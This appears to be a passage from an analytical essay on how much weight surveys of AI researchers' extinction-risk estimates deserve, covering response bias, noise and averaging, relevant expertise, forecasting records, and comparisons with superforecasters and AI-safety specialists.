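Grace mentions that those twelve came out of "tens of thousands" of people. If AI Impacts invited at least 20,000 researchers in 2024, the 1,580 respondents it announced amount to a response rate of 8% or less, about half the 2023 rate. A lower rate leaves more room for bias, though it does not prove that the bias is larger. A small bias would be enough to overturn the majority that Alexander cites from this round. If 55% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, people with those estimates would only need to have been about 1.2 times as likely as others to respond for the true share to be half or less.

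The same caution applies to a survey reported in November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). How well the result represents other AI researchers depends on how the organisers chose whom to question and how many replied. The result also concerns policy, and a researcher may want to slow AI down because of job losses or cyberattacks while thinking extinction very unlikely.

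## Whether machine learning expertise bears on extinction risk

Critics of ESPAI doubt that skill in machine learning makes someone worth consulting about human extinction. Even if every researcher answered a perfectly worded question, the survey would only record their opinions. A cardiologist's opinion is good evidence about hearts, but it is no better than anyone else's on house prices.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) write that AI Impacts treated its respondents as having "privileged access to relevant knowledge". The team thinks that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are and how much they differ. It also cites work in the sociology of technology that predicts people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed. Karanam, a member of the team, writes that the views researchers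 gave in the team's own survey were valuable for what they revealed about perceptions of risk, "not in their predictive power".

The objection has three steps:

1. A person's estimate is good evidence about an event if the person has relevant knowledge or a record of accurate forecasts about similar events.
2. Building machine learning models supplies neither when the event is human extinction, which depends on politics, economics and institutions as well as on software.
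3. The median answer therefore adds little to the arguments about the risk, which anyone can examine directly.

Thorstad made this case more generally when the hosts of Bio(un)ethical asked him about surveys. They said that ordinary Americans and Chinese people put existential risk between 1 in 20 and 1 in 7, that domain experts say 1 in 20 for this century, and that superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts) say 1 in 100. When they asked whether all these groups were wrong, Thorstad replied, "More or less." His reasons apply to anyone's forecast of existential risk.

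He has also written on the Effective Altruism Forum that probability assignments are "not arguments, but rather statements in need of argument". He was discussing models of how existential risk will change over future centuries, but the remark also applies well to the third step. It isn't enough to establish the objection by itself, though. People reasonably rely on a doctor's prognosis without hearing the reasoning, because they know doctors have seen many similar patients. Whether a bare number from a machine learning researcher deserves similar trust depends on the second step.

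Thorstad's view of academic authority helps to explain his caution. He thinks the public listens to academics because they do the research before announcing results, and that academics who speculate in public trade on a reputation they didn't earn by speculating. He was talking about philosophers, but ESPAI's respondents are in a similar position. Their machine learning papers passed review at NeurIPS or ICML, but nobody has checked their estimates of extinction risk.

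### Noise and shared mistakes

In the interview, Thorstad describes a forecast as the product of three things, which can be written as a simple sum:

forecast = truth + random noise + systematic bias.

Forecasts get noisier as their subject gets harder to predict. Thorstad thinks forecasts of existential risk contain very little truth, a lot of noise and a good deal of bias. He points out that survey answers are "all over the place", as one would expect if he is right.

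Answers that vary widely can still be informative when combined. If people's errors are independent, the noise in an average of n answers is 1/√n as large as the noise in one answer. Averaging the 1,321 answers to the broadest extinction question would then cut a typical individual error of 20 percentage points to about half a point. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace accepts that respondents disagree so much that each must be fairly inaccurate on average, but adds that this disagreement doesn't show how good their judgement is as a group.

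Averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. Thorstad also argues that averages exaggerate very small risks. If 99 people put a risk at one in a million and one person puts it at 50%, the average is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times what almost everyone believes. This is a good reason to distrust ESPAI's mean of 16.2%, but it doesn't apply to medians. The median in this example is still one in a million.

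For the 5% median to be far too high, at least half of the respondents must have overestimated the risk. If the true probability is close to zero, nobody can underestimate it by more than a fraction of a percentage point, so nearly all large errors are overestimates. People guessing without any relevant knowledge would then produce a median that was much too high, even if they had never discussed the subject with one another.

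Thorstad suspects bias mainly among effective altruists. He says their views about what will kill everyone have shifted together by orders of magnitude, which suggests to him that people on the same internet forums are talking each other into positions. This criticism applies less strongly to ESPAI, because most of its respondents are not effective altruists.

The forum post *Red teaming existential risk from AI* attributes experts' warnings to motivated reasoning and a general foreboding about the future, which could affect anyone. It cites the psychologist Tali Sharot on people's tendency to be more optimistic about their own lives than about the world. But AI researchers are not especially gloomy about AI. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% thought that its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier poll. Most ESPAI respondents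 also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, so general foreboding does not easily explain their 5% estimate.

### Which parts of the question researchers understand

The second step of the objection is too strong as it stands, because an estimate of extinction risk combines several judgements and machine learning researchers know a lot about some of them. Suppose a researcher gives these probabilities:

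- 80% that someone will build machines far more capable than people;
- 25% that their developers will lose control of them, if they exist;
- 25% that humanity will then die out or permanently lose its power.

The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 5%. Machine learning expertise bears directly on the first figure. It also helps with the second, since researchers know how training shapes a system's behaviour and how often tests miss a fault. It has little to do with the third. If the researcher is right about the first two figures but has set the third ten times too high, the overall estimate is also ten times too high, and the correct answer is 0.5%.

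Estimating even the first figure may take more than technical knowledge. One route to machines far more capable than people is the "singularity", in which AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate. Thorstad objects that many accounts of it assume constant or increasing returns to research, an assumption that mainstream social scientists who study research and investment do not usually make. If he is right, economists can contribute as much on this point as programmers.

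The third figure is difficult to estimate because nobody has experienced human extinction. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* therefore argues that estimates of the threat from technology should start at zero, the rate at which such catastrophes have happened so far. Thorstad also appeals to base rates in the interview. Many species survive for millions of years, and he says that only one mammal, a species of rat on a single island, is known to have died out in a pandemic.

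Base rates are a sensible starting point but weak evidence about a new kind of event. No earlier species has built machines that might outthink it. People also could never have observed their own extinction, so its absence from the historical record is less reassuring than it looks.

### What Christiano and Grace defend

Christiano largely accepts the second step. His reply in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* defends the choice of respondents but drops any claim that their extinction estimates carry special authority. That fits the survey's full name, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The respondents are experts on progress in AI, and readers who quote the extinction figure as an expert estimate are reading too much into the title.

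Grace gives two reasons for asking researchers anyway. The first is that people have often assumed that nobody working in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, she writes in the FAQ, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured, but the surveys show that it is false.

This argument gives researchers' opinions more weight than it may seem to, because anyone who would treat their confidence as evidence of safety must also treat their concern as at least some evidence of danger. A critic who dismisses the 5% estimate because machine learning researchers know nothing about extinction can't then be reassured by those who think the risk is negligible.

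How much their concern should change anyone's mind depends on how surprising it is. Suppose a reader starts with a 1% estimate of the risk and would lower it to 0.5% on learning that researchers were unconcerned. The starting estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. If the reader thought it 80% likely that researchers would turn out to be concerned, the estimate after learning that they are, x, is given by

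1% = 0.8 × x + 0.2 × 0.5%,

which makes x about 1.1%. If the reader had thought their concern only 20% likely, the same calculation gives 3%. Grace's first reason therefore works best on people who really did believe that nobody in the field was worried. Anyone who already knew that many researchers were worried has little reason to change their estimate.

Her second reason is that policy depends on guesses in any case. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology has to guess how large the benefits and harms will be. Grace thinks that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. For this to be true, researchers need only know somewhat more than the officials.

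Thorstad disagrees that someone has to supply a probability. He says governments and oil companies planning 50 to 100 years ahead often use scenario planning or robust decision-making, in which they look for policies that work acceptably across many possible futures without deciding exactly how likely each one is. But planners still have to choose which futures to consider. A survey in which thousands of researchers treat loss of control as a real possibility is a reasonable argument for including it, whatever its exact probability.

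Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts are "highly reliable", and would rather people respond with urgent, dedicated analysis than act on the exact figures. Thorstad would object more to the urgency than to the analysis, because he thinks such forecasts should be almost completely discounted.

### The forecasting record

Respondents could still earn trust by being right about other things. The obvious test is their forecasts of AI progress, which concern their own field and can eventually be checked against what happens.

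Machine learning researchers' record of forecasting AI progress is not encouraging so far. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. Some of the change may come from different respondents, since AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, and it is reasonable to revise a forecast when the technology improves. But if the 2023 dates are about right, the 2022 dates were far too late.

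Events since then also suggest that the earlier dates were too cautious. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The result can't settle when HLMI will arrive, because a mathematician worked with the AI and HLMI requires unaided machines to do every task. But it came only four years after the 2022 survey and solved a Millennium Prize problem that had been unsolved since 1859.

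Forecasting AI progress too slowly counts against the respondents' accuracy, but it doesn't show that they overestimate the danger. A researcher can be wrong about when powerful AI will arrive and still be right about what it will do. If it arrives sooner than expected, there is also less time to learn how to control it, which would make the risk higher than respondents thought. A poor record on dates is a reason to trust the 5% estimate less, but it doesn't show whether the true figure is higher or lower.

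### Superforecasters and AI experts

Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, so their estimates are a natural alternative to those of machine learning researchers. In 2022 Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that left fewer than 5,000 people alive, according to AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), which quotes The Economist. That is close to ESPAI's 5%, although the tournament question had a deadline and left out disempowerment.

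Superforecasters were less worried than domain experts. The Bio(un)ethical hosts gave Thorstad figures of 1 in 100 for superforecasters and 1 in 20 for domain experts. Those figures cover existential risk as a whole, so the superforecasters' figure for AI alone can't be above 1%. A reader who prefers a forecasting record to knowledge of the subject would therefore end up with an estimate about a fifth as large, though 1% is still Thorstad's own threshold for alarm.

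Thorstad doesn't accept the superforecasters' estimate either. Their record comes from questions that resolve within six months to two years, and he sees no evidence that skill at such short-term questions extends to forecasts about the fate of humanity. Superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress, so it is not clear that they understand this subject better than the researchers do.

The labels "AI expert" and "superforecaster" were also less reliable than they sound. AI Impacts notes that the organisers invited Zach Stein-Perlman as an AI expert, though he was not one. Another participant later commented that the organisers had apparently counted them as a superforecaster by mistake, and that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion. These cases are a reason not to attribute the gap between the groups entirely to their different kinds of expertise, though two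 cases don't show that the groups were badly chosen overall.

Thorstad is reluctant to offer an estimate. According to the Bio(un)ethical hosts, he said on another podcast that if he had to give one, he would go a couple of orders of magnitude below the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 6 for this century, or roughly 1 in 600. Thorstad has no record of forecasting extinction either, and his argument about noise applies to low estimates as much as to high ones.

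Thorstad says that when he talks to effective altruists, they usually agree within an hour that there is little evidence either way, and from then on "all of the disagreement is about priors", meaning how plausible each side found the claim to begin with. In an interview with Haimes, recorded in October 2025, he named AI first among the existential risks that people exaggerate. Someone who starts with that view will give the surveys little weight, but someone who starts out thinking that a new and more capable kind of agent is obviously dangerous can also discard them and still be very worried.

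### Whether knowing more makes people more worried

If machine learning is the wrong kind of expertise, the right kind might be knowledge of AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could go wrong and how to prevent it. Field's survey of about 110 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested their knowledge of the subject and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. This supports the objection to ESPAI because it suggests that a typical respondent has not examined the arguments about extinction risk.

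But Field also found that the experts who knew least about the subject were the least concerned, which counts against the idea that better-informed respondents would give lower estimates. One explanation is that the arguments are good and people become more worried when they learn them. Another is that people who are already worried seek out the arguments, while people who find the idea silly never read far enough to learn the vocabulary. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

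People who specialise in existential risk give much higher estimates than ESPAI's respondents. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit for leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. If they reached that figure by learning about the subject, ESPAI's 5% is probably too low. If most of them chose the field because they already thought the risk was high, the 25% is better evidence of who joins the field than of the risk from AI.

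Reading habits may explain part of the pattern. Field describes Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with around 100 AI experts, which found that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical work. Much of the classic case for AI risk is philosophical, so some researchers may be unfamiliar with it because of its style, rather than having considered and rejected it.

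Knowledge of the subject seems to have a modest effect on ordinary researchers' views. The ESPAI respondents who had thought most about it differed little from the rest, and by far less than the gap between 5% and 25%. They may not have studied it, but if exposure to the arguments were enough to convince most researchers that the danger is very large, or that it is negligible, the difference would probably be bigger.
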